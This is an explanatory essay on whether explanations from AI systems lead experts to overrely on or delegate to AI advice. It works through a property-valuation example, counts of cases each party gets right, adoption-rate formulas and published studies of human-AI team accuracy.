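# Overreliance on explainable AI in tasks where people and AI complement each other

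## Overreliance, delegation and complementarity: the basic ideas

Explainable AI (XAI) is AI that gives reasons for its output, such as the features that most influenced it, a few similar cases or a written rationale. Organisations mostly want it where a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor might see a prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital, or a judge deciding on bail might see an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Organisations hope that an expert who can see the reasons will follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Explanations might reduce or increase overreliance, and the effect matters most where the expert would often be right in the cases the AI gets wrong.

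### A valuer, a flat and an AI system

A property valuer has to judge whether a flat is overpriced. Her firm's AI system was trained on thousands of past sales and has the flat's address, floor area, year of construction and asking price. The valuer remembers far fewer sales, but she has visited the flat and smelled damp in the back bedroom, and the database has no field for damp.

The system's output, "overpriced" or "not overpriced", is AI advice: a recommendation from an AI system to a person who makes the final decision. The valuer delegates when she lets the AI settle the case. She can do this formally, by sending the flat to automatic valuation before she has seen any output, or informally, by reading the advice and signing it without checking. Agreement by itself is not delegation. If she compares the advice with her notes from the visit and reaches the same answer, she has decided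 the case herself. (The firm's records will look the same either way, which makes informal delegation hard to measure. Experiments often have to count how many recommendations people accept.)

Suppose the AI's output is "not overpriced", which is wrong because of the damp. If the valuer accepts it, she overrelies. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right, as she would if the output were "overpriced", correctly, and she rejected it because she likes the new kitchen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses both terms this way and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. The terms describe what someone does, not how they feel about the system, so a valuer who distrusts the AI can still overrely on it. Nobody can tell which error she made without a later standard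 of truth, such as the flat's sale price.

Some overreliance does not reduce accuracy. If the valuer would have missed the damp anyway, she would have been wrong with or without the AI. Accuracy falls when she had the right answer and gave it up. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, count these cases separately. They call it a "negative consultation" when someone drops a correct first judgement for wrong advice, and a "positive consultation" when right advice corrects a mistaken one. In their scheme, only these two kinds of change affect the final score.

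Complementarity means that the expert and the AI are right on different cases, or hold different information, so a good combination could beat both. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace it to two sources. One is information, as when the valuer knows about the damp and the AI has the sales records. The other is capability. Given the same file, the AI may pick up small regularities across thousands of sales, while the valuer can reason about an odd floor plan unlike any she has seen. To study information on its own, they had people estimate house prices with the help of an AI and gave some of them a photograph of each house that the AI lacked, much as the valuer has her visit.

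Many researchers use the same word for an outcome. For Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a person and an AI achieve complementarity when

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)},

where L is the error over a set of cases. It is safer to call this outcome complementary performance, because the condition can hold without it. The valuer's visit gives her something to add. If she then signs every output unread, the team's error is simply the AI's error, and the visit was wasted.

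### What an explanation of the flat's price looks like

Two of the main kinds of AI explanation look much like methods that property valuers used to justify prices long before explainable AI. Hedonic appraisal, which *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026) dates back to 1939, puts a value on each component of a property. The sales comparison approach starts from similar properties that have already sold.

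Feature weights resemble hedonic appraisal. For the flat, the valuer might see a bar chart in which the district and floor area raise the estimate, while the year of construction and ground-floor position lower it. A popular way to compute the bars is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a prediction among its inputs. Matschak and colleagues used it in a task much like the valuer's, where people judged whether a car was worth more or less than $15,000. Such a chart can be local, covering this one flat, or global, showing how the AI treats floor area across all flats.

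The most useful part of such a chart may be what it leaves out. It has no bar for damp, so the valuer can work out that the estimate does not count damp directly. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) suggest using feature weights in this way, to check whether something a person has noticed is already in the AI's estimate.

Showing similar cases resembles sales comparison. The valuer would see perhaps three flats from neighbouring streets, of about the same size and age, with their sale dates and prices. She can dispute these more easily than a bar on a chart, because she may know, for example, that one of the buildings has a lift and the one she is valuing does not. How useful the cases are depends a lot on how the system picks them. *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* reports that earlier systems mostly used hand-written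 rules about distance and raw features, and it presents a method that learns the selection from data.

A written rationale is text generated by a language model, such as "The asking price is in line with recent sales in the district, and good transport links make up for the age of the building." This is the easiest kind of explanation to read and probably the easiest to believe. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier work that people tend to accept long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The rationale about the flat leaves out damp, as the bar chart does, but nothing in the fluent prose shows that it is missing.

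Explanations can also take other forms, such as explicit rules ("ground floor and built before 1950, therefore below the district average"). A confidence score shows how likely the AI is to be right but gives no reason, so it does not count as an explanation here. It still matters because it is the obvious simpler alternative. Matschak and colleagues point out that the usual explanation methods approximate a complex model, and that the approximation can be incomplete or misleading, so an explanation should not be treated as a full record of how the system reached its output.

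### Worse than what?

Suppose the firm introduces the AI with explanations, and someone reports that the valuer's decisions are now worse. The report could mean three things.

When a valuer is said to do worse with an AI that explains its advice, the comparison could be with any of three baselines. If the valuer does worse than they would alone, the firm would have done better to leave the AI out. If they do worse than with the same AI and no explanation, the explanation caused the harm, and the firm can switch it off and keep the advice. If they do worse than the AI alone, their involvement is lowering accuracy. The firm should then let the AI decide if only accuracy matters, leaving aside law and accountability.

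Studies often mix up these comparisons. An article from MIT Sloan uses "augmentation" for cases where people with AI beat people alone, and "synergy" for cases where they beat both people alone and AI alone. Neither term covers the comparison between advice with an explanation and advice without one, which is the only comparison that isolates the explanation's effect. A common mistake is to compare unaided people with people who have both advice and explanations, and to credit the explanations with the whole difference.

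In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight earlier results that seemed to show explanations helping. In all eight, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study, on predicting house prices, people working alone were off by $331,000 on average, people with an AI that gave explanations were off by $232,000, and the AI alone was off by $200,000. People did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, and neither comparison shows whether the explanations contributed anything.

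*Knowing (Not) to Know*, an experiment with 149 German real estate agents, found that agents who had seen explanations made smaller errors than those who had not, but larger errors than the AI would have made alone.

As AI systems have improved, it has become harder for a person using AI to outperform the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI 80%. The article argues that when the gap is this large, the greater danger is that people override good advice. This is a fair warning against treating every acceptance of AI advice as a failure, but it concerns AI that is much more accurate than the expert. It tells us little about a valuer who can see what the AI cannot. A firm deciding whether to show her explanations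 should compare how well she does using the same AI with and without them.

### Where the question came from

Researchers were already studying explanations in the days of expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people. Machine learning made explanations more urgent, because the most accurate models were often the hardest to understand. The argument for explanations was that if the valuer sees reasons that make no sense for this flat, she will become suspicious and check.

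Explanations have helped people find a fault in a model at least once. Medical experts examined the explanation of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk. They rightly suspected that the model had picked up a spurious pattern. But they were examining the whole model and looking for faults, whereas a valuer with a queue of flats has to judge individual predictions while getting the valuations done.

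Bansal and colleagues objected that in the experiments meant to confirm the argument, the AI was nearly always far more accurate than the participants. The best strategy was then to copy the AI, so anything that made people copy it more would raise their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation. A fair test needed an AI about as accurate as the people using it.

The study recruited 1,626 participants online for three tasks that require no special training: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as unaided people. On the reviews, it was right 84% of the time, while people in a pilot scored 87% (beer) and 85% (books). On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. Participants could earn a bonus for scoring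 above 90% on the reviews, which they could not do by copying the AI's answers. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for an answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. With the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they got 89% right, more than the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they got 88% right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation, including those one of the researchers wrote by hand, did significantly better than the confidence score on any of the tasks.

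People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right more often when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they were also wrong more often when it was wrong. The explanations had made them more likely to accept the AI's advice regardless of its quality, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as researchers had hoped. In a sample of written answers about how they had worked with the AI, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, and 17 described using them this way.

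The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% over the confidence score in the cases where the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy for people to spot, and participants learned whether they were right after every review. Bansal and colleagues guess that participants may therefore have caught the AI in some plain errors and started to discount it. In the same sample of answers, 30% of the book participants said that they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the logic questions. The guess is plausible, but the valuer may have less chance to catch the AI's errors this way, because she may wait months to learn what a flat sold for, or never find out.

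Bansal and colleagues say that their results may not hold for specialists in high-stakes work. The participants were not experts, they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, and they had no information that the AI lacked. Still, the experiment means we can no longer assume that an explanation helps people catch errors.

### The claim

Together, these ideas lead to the claim that explanations increase delegation and that, where complementarity is high, more delegation results in poorer decisions. Organisations adopting XAI have reason to examine this claim, and its two parts need separate evidence.

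Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) provide direct evidence for the effect on delegation. In *Please take over*, they found that real estate agents handed more apartment valuations to an AI when they could see how it worked. Agents with extensive knowledge of the field were generally more inclined to do so, even though they presumably had the most to contribute. Bansal and colleagues' result also supports the effect on delegation, but less directly, because they measured acceptance of advice rather than a formal handover.

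The effect on decisions is less clear from the definitions alone. The firm loses a correct decision when the valuer hands over a flat that only she would have judged correctly, and gains one when she hands over a flat that only the AI judges correctly. High complementarity can mean that there are many flats of both kinds, so the effect depends on which ones she hands over. An expert who knew exactly where her own judgement was weak could delegate more and do better. The agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* did delegate more after seeing explanations, and their results improved, but they had only the same eight facts about each apartment that the AI had. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the person delegating has information the AI lacks, such as from visiting the flat.

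## Finding out whether expert and AI complement or replace each other

Before it adopts anything, the firm can use old cases to estimate how many flats only the valuer would judge correctly.

### Counting four groups of cases

The firm picks a sample of flats whose true status it can establish, for example from later sale prices. The valuer and the AI judge each flat separately. Someone then compares both answers with the truth and sorts the flats into four groups: both right, only the AI right, only the valuer right, and both wrong.

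The valuer and the AI have to make their judgements separately. If the valuer sees the AI's output before she answers, she will adopt some of its answers, and the count will make the two look more alike than they are.

Here are two invented tasks of 1,000 cases each.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 740 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 180 |
| Only the expert right | 170 | 20 |
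| Both wrong | 50 | 60 |
| AI accuracy | 78% | 92% |
| Expert accuracy | 77% | 76% |
| Ceiling | 95% | 94% |
| Complementarity potential | 17 points | 2 points |

The ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary chooser who takes the right answer whenever either party has it. The chooser fails only where both are wrong, so

ceiling = 1 − share of cases both get wrong.

The complementarity potential is the gap between that ceiling and the more accurate of the two working alone. In Task A it is 95 − 78 = 17 points, and in Task B it is 94 − 92 = 2 points. (There is a shortcut: the potential always equals the share of cases that only the less accurate party gets right, which is 170 in 1,000 for Task A and 20 in 1,000 for Task B.)

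The experts in the two tasks are about equally good, and the ceilings are nearly the same. But in Task B the AI is already right in almost every case the expert gets right. If the expert catches all 20 AI errors she could catch but wrongly overrules the AI on 21 of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, the firm would have done better to use the AI alone.

The firm can also use the same four numbers to work out what a disagreement means. When a question has only two possible answers, the expert and the AI agree if both are right or both are wrong. In Task A they agree on 650 cases, and the AI is right on 600 of those, or 92%. They disagree on the other 350, and the AI is right on only 51% of those, so the expert's disagreement is a serious warning that the AI may be wrong. In Task B the AI is right 92.5% of the time when the expert agrees and 90% of the time when she doesn't, so the firm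 learns little from her disagreement.

This comparison matters because the ceiling includes lucky guesses. If the firm replaced the expert in Task A with a coin flip, the coin would be right on about half of the AI's 220 errors, giving a ceiling of 89% and an apparent potential of 11 points. Nobody could achieve that gain, because the AI would be right 78% of the time whether or not the coin agreed with it, so nothing would indicate when to follow the coin.

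Even in Task A, where the expert clearly knows something, the firm has roughly even odds of following the right one if all it knows is that the expert and the AI disagree. To gain the 17 points, it needs another clue, such as the smell of damp, to tell the 170 cases from the 180.

### Counts from real tasks

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. Their figures for the first diagnoses and the AI's answers give the four groups for each study. The potential is between 9 and 16 points in all seven.

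In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI, so they partly chose where it made errors. The two studies with a real AI concerned spinal fractures on X-rays and colorectal lesions on video. The fracture study is nearly identical to Task A, although it used only 12 X-ray images. Doctors with AI outperformed both doctors alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies, including both with a real AI.

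Two other counts come from non-clinical tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 952 test items and uses the majority vote of several people as the human answer. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a group of specially trained language models with a majority of senior experts on 89 items.

| Task | Both right | Only AI right | Only people right | Both wrong | Potential |
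|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fractures (Campagner and colleagues) | 61% | 16% | 17% | 5% | 16 points |
| Colorectal lesions (Campagner and colleagues) | 63% | 10% | 14% | 13% | 10 points |
| 952 mixed items (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) | 41% | 28% | 9% | 22% | 9 points |
| 89 social-science items (*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*) | 27% | 36% | 15% | 22% | 15 points |

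On the 952 items, the researchers also built a rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer. It scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone and a ceiling of 77.8%, so it gained 0.4 of the 8.9 possible points. The paper on the 89 items gives no such test, and it warns that the ceiling was calculated afterwards using the right answers, so it isn't a rule anyone could apply. A potential is best treated as a reason to look for a good combination, not as a forecast of the gain.

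*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found much the same on questions about the safety of AI systems. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. Always choosing correctly between the group's answer and the AI's would have scored more than ten points above either alone. In practice, giving people the AI's help raised or lowered their accuracy by a few points.

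The potential also varied by subject. On deceptive alignment (AI that only appears to share its developers' aims), people got relatively many items right that the AI got wrong. On bias and fairness, the AI was more often the only one with the right answer. A firm with a mixed caseload should therefore count each kind of case separately, because an overall count could average a Task A with a Task B.

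The study also compared the AI with a second AI from another company. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a person's errors and a model's. If that holds elsewhere, a second AI is a weaker check on the first than a person of similar accuracy would be.

### Why accuracy figures can't settle the question

Comparing the overall accuracy of the expert and the AI leaves the potential almost completely open, although it would be much less work and vendors and professional bodies may already have published the figures. With the 78% and 77% from Task A, the potential could be anywhere from zero to 22 points. If the expert is right only where the AI is also right, the two share 220 errors and the potential is zero. If they never err on the same case, it is 22 points.

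Suppose the valuer and the AI each give a probability that a flat is overpriced. Following whoever is more confident can go badly wrong even if both are calibrated, meaning that of the flats to which either gives 90%, for example, nine in ten really are overpriced. This happens in the following invented set of 225 flats.

| Flats | Valuer's probability | AI's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
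| 180 | 90% | 90% | overpriced |
| 20 | 90% | 20% | not overpriced |
| 20 | 20% | 90% | not overpriced |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | overpriced |

The valuer gives 200 flats a 90% chance of being overpriced, and 180 of them are. She gives another 25 flats a 20% chance, and 5 of them are. She is perfectly calibrated, and so is the AI. Each alone is right on 200 of the 225 flats, or 89%. But on the 40 flats where they disagree, the more confident one is always wrong, so the rule of following the more confident one is right on only 180 flats, or 80%. Averaging their probabilities gives 55% on each of those 40 flats, which also wrongly labels them overpriced.

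*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this problem is general. It considers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, and requires only that the rule never do worse than the *less* accurate party in any setting. The only rules that meet this requirement always follow the same party, except when a probability is exactly 50%, where the choice makes no difference, or when a party is certain. If a calibrated valuer gives a flat 0% or 100%, following her is safe whatever the AI's output. At 95%, following her is no longer guaranteed to be safe, because she is calibrated over all the flats to which she gives 95%, but perhaps not over those where the AI disagrees.

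The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible settings, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. A firm that averages may well do better than either party, but it can't know this from accuracy and confidence alone. Peng and colleagues name two things that make combination work in other fields. The first is independence between the parties' predictions, which a firm can't arrange when valuer and AI look at the same flats. The second is data on how both parties behave on the same cases. The four-group count is the simplest data of that kind. In the table above, the flat is not overpriced whenever valuer and AI disagree, and a firm that applied this rule would get 220 of 225 answers right.

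### Complements and substitutes

Counting answers ignores the evidence behind them, and sometimes that hides most of what a combination could do. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from the evidence. They use "signal" for anything that carries information about the truth, such as the valuer's observations or the AI's output. The value of a signal S is the loss it could remove if someone used it as well as possible:

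v(S) = L₀ − L(S),

where L₀ is the expected loss from the best decision made with no information, and L(S) is the lowest expected loss that anyone could reach using S. If H is the human's signal and A the AI's, then what the AI adds to the human is v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H). The two signals are complements when v(A, H) is greater than v(A) + v(H), and substitutes when it is smaller.

Their example is a rare disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI use different evidence, and each flags 70% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. In a population of a million, 1,000 people are ill. The doctor flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so a flagged person has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true for a person flagged by the AI. If treatment is justified only when illness is more likely than not (a threshold chosen here for simplicity), neither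 flag alone leads to treatment, and each signal has zero value by itself. Both flag 490 of the ill people and about 100 of the healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill. That is high enough to justify treatment, so the two signals are valuable together.

The four-group count would miss this if it recorded only treatment decisions. Working alone, neither the doctor nor the AI would treat anyone, so both would be wrong about the same 1,000 people and the potential would be zero. When the important cases are rare, it's better to record each party's probability or suspicion as well as its final answer.

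At the other extreme, an AI may summarise the same X-ray that the radiologist is already reading. It could be very useful to someone with no training and still add almost nothing for her. Amin and colleagues point out that an AI can also improve on a standard test by getting better at what the expert already knows. Its score rises, and the expert gains nothing. (They measure this redundancy by the information overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the expert already has, which matters again when people misjudge how much the advice adds.)

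The formal definition of complements is stricter than a firm needs. Suppose half of the flats in Task A really are overpriced, so that someone with no information would be wrong 50% of the time. The AI removes 28 of those 50 points of error and the expert removes 27. These add up to 55, but the joint value can't exceed 50, so it must be less than the sum. The two signals are therefore substitutes in this sense, although choosing perfectly between them would gain 17 points. Someone deciding whether to adopt the AI needs to know v(A | H), and someone thinking of doing without the expert needs to know v(H | A). Both can be large even when the signals are formally substitutes.

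*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate these quantities from records. The firm would first fit a statistical model that predicts the truth from the valuer's answers alone, and work out how well the best decisions based on those predictions would do. It would then do the same with a second model that also uses the AI's output. The improvement from the first to the second is an estimate of what the AI could add to her judgement. Swapping the roles gives an estimate of what she could add to the AI. The firm needs to score both models on cases that it didn't use to fit them, since otherwise the larger model will look better than it is.

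This method would credit a coin flip with adding nothing, which is its main advantage over the raw ceiling. It can also include other signals, such as inspection notes, to check whether the valuer or the AI is failing to use them. If the AI seems to add little, its output may be uninformative, or the valuer may already be using the same information from another source.

### Different information and different abilities

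Hemmer and colleagues ran one experiment on each of their two sources of complementarity. Their terms differ slightly from those used so far. In their example of 25 cases, the AI is wrong on 13, the person is wrong on 15, and both are wrong on 5. Always choosing the right answer when either has it would correct 8 of the AI's 13 errors. They call this the "inherent" potential, which is the quantity in the tables above.

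They also count the remaining 5 as "collaborative" potential, because two parties who are both wrong can sometimes find the right answer together. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour where the AI finds no cancer, and comparing their reasons might lead her to the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour.

In the experiment on information, participants recruited online estimated the prices of 15 houses. For each house, they gave their own estimate first and then adjusted the AI's, which was based on the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 people whose data the researchers kept, 48 also saw a photograph of each house. The inherent potential here is the average reduction in error from always taking whichever estimate, the person's or the AI's, is closer to the actual price.

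| Average error or potential | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of that potential realised | 34% | 45% |

On their own, people with the photograph were still considerably less accurate than the AI, but when they worked with it, they improved on it by about $15,000. The small improvement without the photograph could easily be chance. An expert can therefore be less accurate than the AI and still be worth having, provided she sees something it can't. Participants with the photograph also realised a larger share of the potential. On balance, having private information didn't lead them to dismiss the AI's advice, though it could have.

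In the experiment on abilities, 144 people classified distorted photographs of things like dogs and cars into 16 categories. They saw the same images as the AI, so neither had extra information. Some participants worked with an ordinary AI. Others worked with one that the researchers had trained partly on people's answers, to improve it on images that people find hard. On the 15 images in the test, both AIs were wrong 27% of the time, and people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time.

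With the ordinary AI, the inherent potential was only 6 points, and people were wrong 25% of the time. With the complementary AI, the potential was 25 points, and they were wrong 15% of the time. Participants realised 89% of the potential with the complementary AI, against 58% with the ordinary AI. However, they also rejected more of the complementary AI's correct answers, which led to a net loss of 10 points, compared with about 2 with the ordinary AI.

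So which cases an AI gets wrong can matter as much as how many it gets wrong. The experiment doesn't show that a firm should buy a less accurate but more complementary system, because the researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them. Over the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%. Neither experiment involved specialists or explanations of the AI's advice.

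### When combinations have beaten the better party

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

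The average combines very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments they discuss, an AI with 73% accuracy helped people with two tasks. Its help raised people's accuracy from 81% to 90% at identifying birds. At spotting fake hotel reviews, it raised their accuracy from 55% to 69%, which was still below the 73% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

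Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be right. But a person made the final decision in over 95% of these studies, and the people judging hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time on a question with two answers, barely better than chance. They may instead have had very little to add. Overall accuracies can't separate these two explanations, but a count of the four groups for each task would help.

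The type of task also mattered. In decisions between fixed options, like the valuer's, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, while in tasks such as writing or making images, the results leaned towards gains. Neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence made a significant difference to the average result.

A newer synthesis covers experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the data. The version of October 26, 2026 includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the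 AI alone.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. But this finding compares different experiments, which may have differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. The details also call for some caution because the data extraction was automated and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Extraction errors seem unlikely to explain the main result, though, because it agrees so closely with the earlier one.

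Many medical studies also don't test the AI alone. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 66% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared also rose, from 82% to 87%, although the review reports that the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. These figures don't show whether the clinicians did better than the AI alone.

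People and AI sometimes do better together. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with help from a language model that was given the output of a conventional ordering algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people with only the algorithm and the language model with only the algorithm. Still, a firm that knows nothing else about its task should expect the combination to do worse than the better of the two alone, especially if that is the AI. It would have good reason to expect otherwise if its own count showed a large potential for the two to complement each other.

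### How the count goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to give the valuer only a file, because old cases are kept as records and it seems fairer to show her the same fields that the AI uses. But the file leaves out the damp she would notice on a visit, and such observations are much of the reason to involve her. The photograph experiment gives an idea of the size of the error: the potential Hemmer and colleagues measured was nearly a third lower without the photographs. If the valuer normally visits flats, she has to visit them for the test too, or the firm has to at least use judgements she recorded after past visits, before any AI could influence them.

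The human answers in the count should also reflect who will do the work. Several of the studies above used the majority answer of a group, but a firm that sends one valuer to each flat should count one valuer's answers.

The choice of test cases also affects the result. A test set full of unusual flats will exaggerate what the valuer can add, and one made up of standard flats in large blocks will hide it. Choosing cases for convenience can also distort the sample. If the firm uses only flats that have sold, it leaves out the overpriced ones whose owners gave up on selling. If it uses sales on which the AI was trained, the AI will perform better in the test than it will on new flats.

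The number of cases also matters, because the potential depends on one group of cases that may be small. The 17 points in Task A are uncertain by about 2 points either way with 1,000 cases, and by about 7 with 100. With the 89 items in the social-science study, the 15 points could plausibly be anything from 7 to 22. In Task B, a sample of 100 cases would contain about two that only the expert gets right, and the firm could easily draw none or five.

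The ground truth may be unreliable. In the photograph experiment, the "true" prices were listing prices, which are what sellers asked, not what buyers paid. In medicine, the ground truth is often the consensus of other experts, which favours an expert who shares their habits, including their mistakes.

Random errors in the truth labels make a task look more complementary than it is. Suppose 10% of the labels in Task B are wrong. Of the 180 cases that only the AI gets right, 18 will now appear to be cases that only the expert gets right, and 2 of her 20 will move the other way. Her group grows from 20 to 36, and the measured potential rises from 2 points to 3.6. In Task A the same errors change the potential by only about a tenth of a point, because the two groups are almost the same size and the mistakes mostly cancel. When a count finds only a few cases that the expert alone gets right,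 the firm should have someone re-examine each of them before concluding that she adds anything.

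## Working out what more delegation does to accuracy

Counting the cases in each of the four groups shows how many the valuer and the AI each get right. The firm's accuracy also depends on what she does when they disagree. If explanations change how often she accepts the AI's answer in those cases, the firm can calculate the effect on accuracy from the same four groups.

### Two adoption rates

Suppose the valuer writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's. If the two agree, she keeps her answer. If they disagree, she either keeps her own or adopts the AI's.

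Her correct adoption rate is the share of the cases only the AI gets right in which she adopts its answer. Her wrong adoption rate is the share of the cases only she gets right in which she gives way. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one side of a disagreement is right, so

team accuracy = both right + (only AI right × correct adoption rate) + (only expert right × (1 − wrong adoption rate)).

In Tasks A and B, the AI alone was right on 180 cases in 1,000. The expert alone was right on 170 in Task A but only 20 in Task B. Suppose that without explanations she has a correct adoption rate of 0.7 and a wrong adoption rate of 0.3. The firm then adds explanations that she finds persuasive, and the rates rise to 0.9 and 0.8. (These rates are invented, like the tasks.)

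| Cases out of 1,000 | Task A, no explanations | Task A, explanations | Task B, no explanations | Task B, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 740 | 740 |
| Right answers adopted from the AI | 126 | 162 | 126 | 162 |
| Expert's own right answers kept | 119 | 34 | 14 | 4 |
| Team accuracy | 84.5% | 79.6% | 88.0% | 90.6% |

The expert changes her behaviour in the same way in both tasks. In each, she adopts 36 more right answers from the AI. But she gives up 85 of her own right answers in Task A and only 10 in Task B, so accuracy falls by 4.9 points in Task A and rises by 2.6 in Task B.

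The firm could easily miss the harm that explanations do in Task A. Even with them, the expert does better than she would alone (77%) and better than the AI alone (78%). The firm would see the loss only if it compared her accuracy with and without explanations for the same advice. In Task B the explanations help, but the firm would do even better using the AI alone, which would be right 92% of the time.

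Experiments often report the two rates under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) repeats two widely used definitions from Schemmer and colleagues. Their "relative AI reliance" is the correct adoption rate, and their "relative self-reliance" is one minus the wrong adoption rate.

Other measures sound similar but have a different denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists a measure of overreliance that divides the number of right answers people gave up by the number of all disagreements, including those where the AI was right. For the expert in Task A without explanations, that gives 51 out of 350, or 15%, although her wrong adoption rate is 30%. The same review lists the "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer. It would rise from 51% to 85% in Task A and from 66% to 89% in Task B, so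 the switch fraction alone wouldn't show that accuracy fell in one task and rose in the other.

The formula holds only if the expert keeps every answer that she and the AI agree on. An explanation could make her drop one, for example if the AI's reasons for it make no sense and she starts to doubt it. She and the AI are both right in most cases, so even a small effect would matter. If she dropped 2% of the 600 shared right answers in Task A, she would get another 12 cases wrong. With more than two possible answers, the expert and the AI can also disagree while both are wrong, and the formula would need an extra term for the cases where she then finds the right answer.

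### When more adoption does no harm

Subtracting the accuracy before the explanations from the accuracy after them gives

change in accuracy = (only AI right × rise in correct adoption) − (only expert right × rise in wrong adoption).

If both adoption rates rise by the same amount, the change in accuracy is that rise times (only AI right − only expert right). This difference equals the AI's accuracy minus the expert's, because the cases both get right count equally towards each. In Task A the difference is one point, so if both rates rose by 0.2, accuracy would go up by 0.2 points, too little to notice. In Task B the difference is 16 points, and the same rise would add 3.2 points.

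High complementarity alone therefore does not make more delegation harmful. Even in Task A, explanations that helped the expert recognise good advice could raise accuracy considerably. If her correct adoption rate rose to 0.9 while her wrong adoption rate stayed at 0.3, accuracy in Task A would reach 88.1%.

Accuracy falls if wrong adoption rises by more than X times the rise in correct adoption, where X is the number of cases only the AI gets right divided by the number only the expert gets right. X is 1.06 in Task A and 9 in Task B. In the worked example, wrong adoption rose 2.5 times as much as correct adoption, so accuracy fell in Task A but not in Task B.

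Explanations do sometimes seem to make people follow right and wrong advice more often by roughly equal amounts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no measurable difference between right and wrong advice in how much written explanations affected people's willingness to follow it. Other results are harder to classify. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people adopted correct advice more often with examples than with feature-based explanations, but also adopted wrong advice more often with examples than with no explanation.

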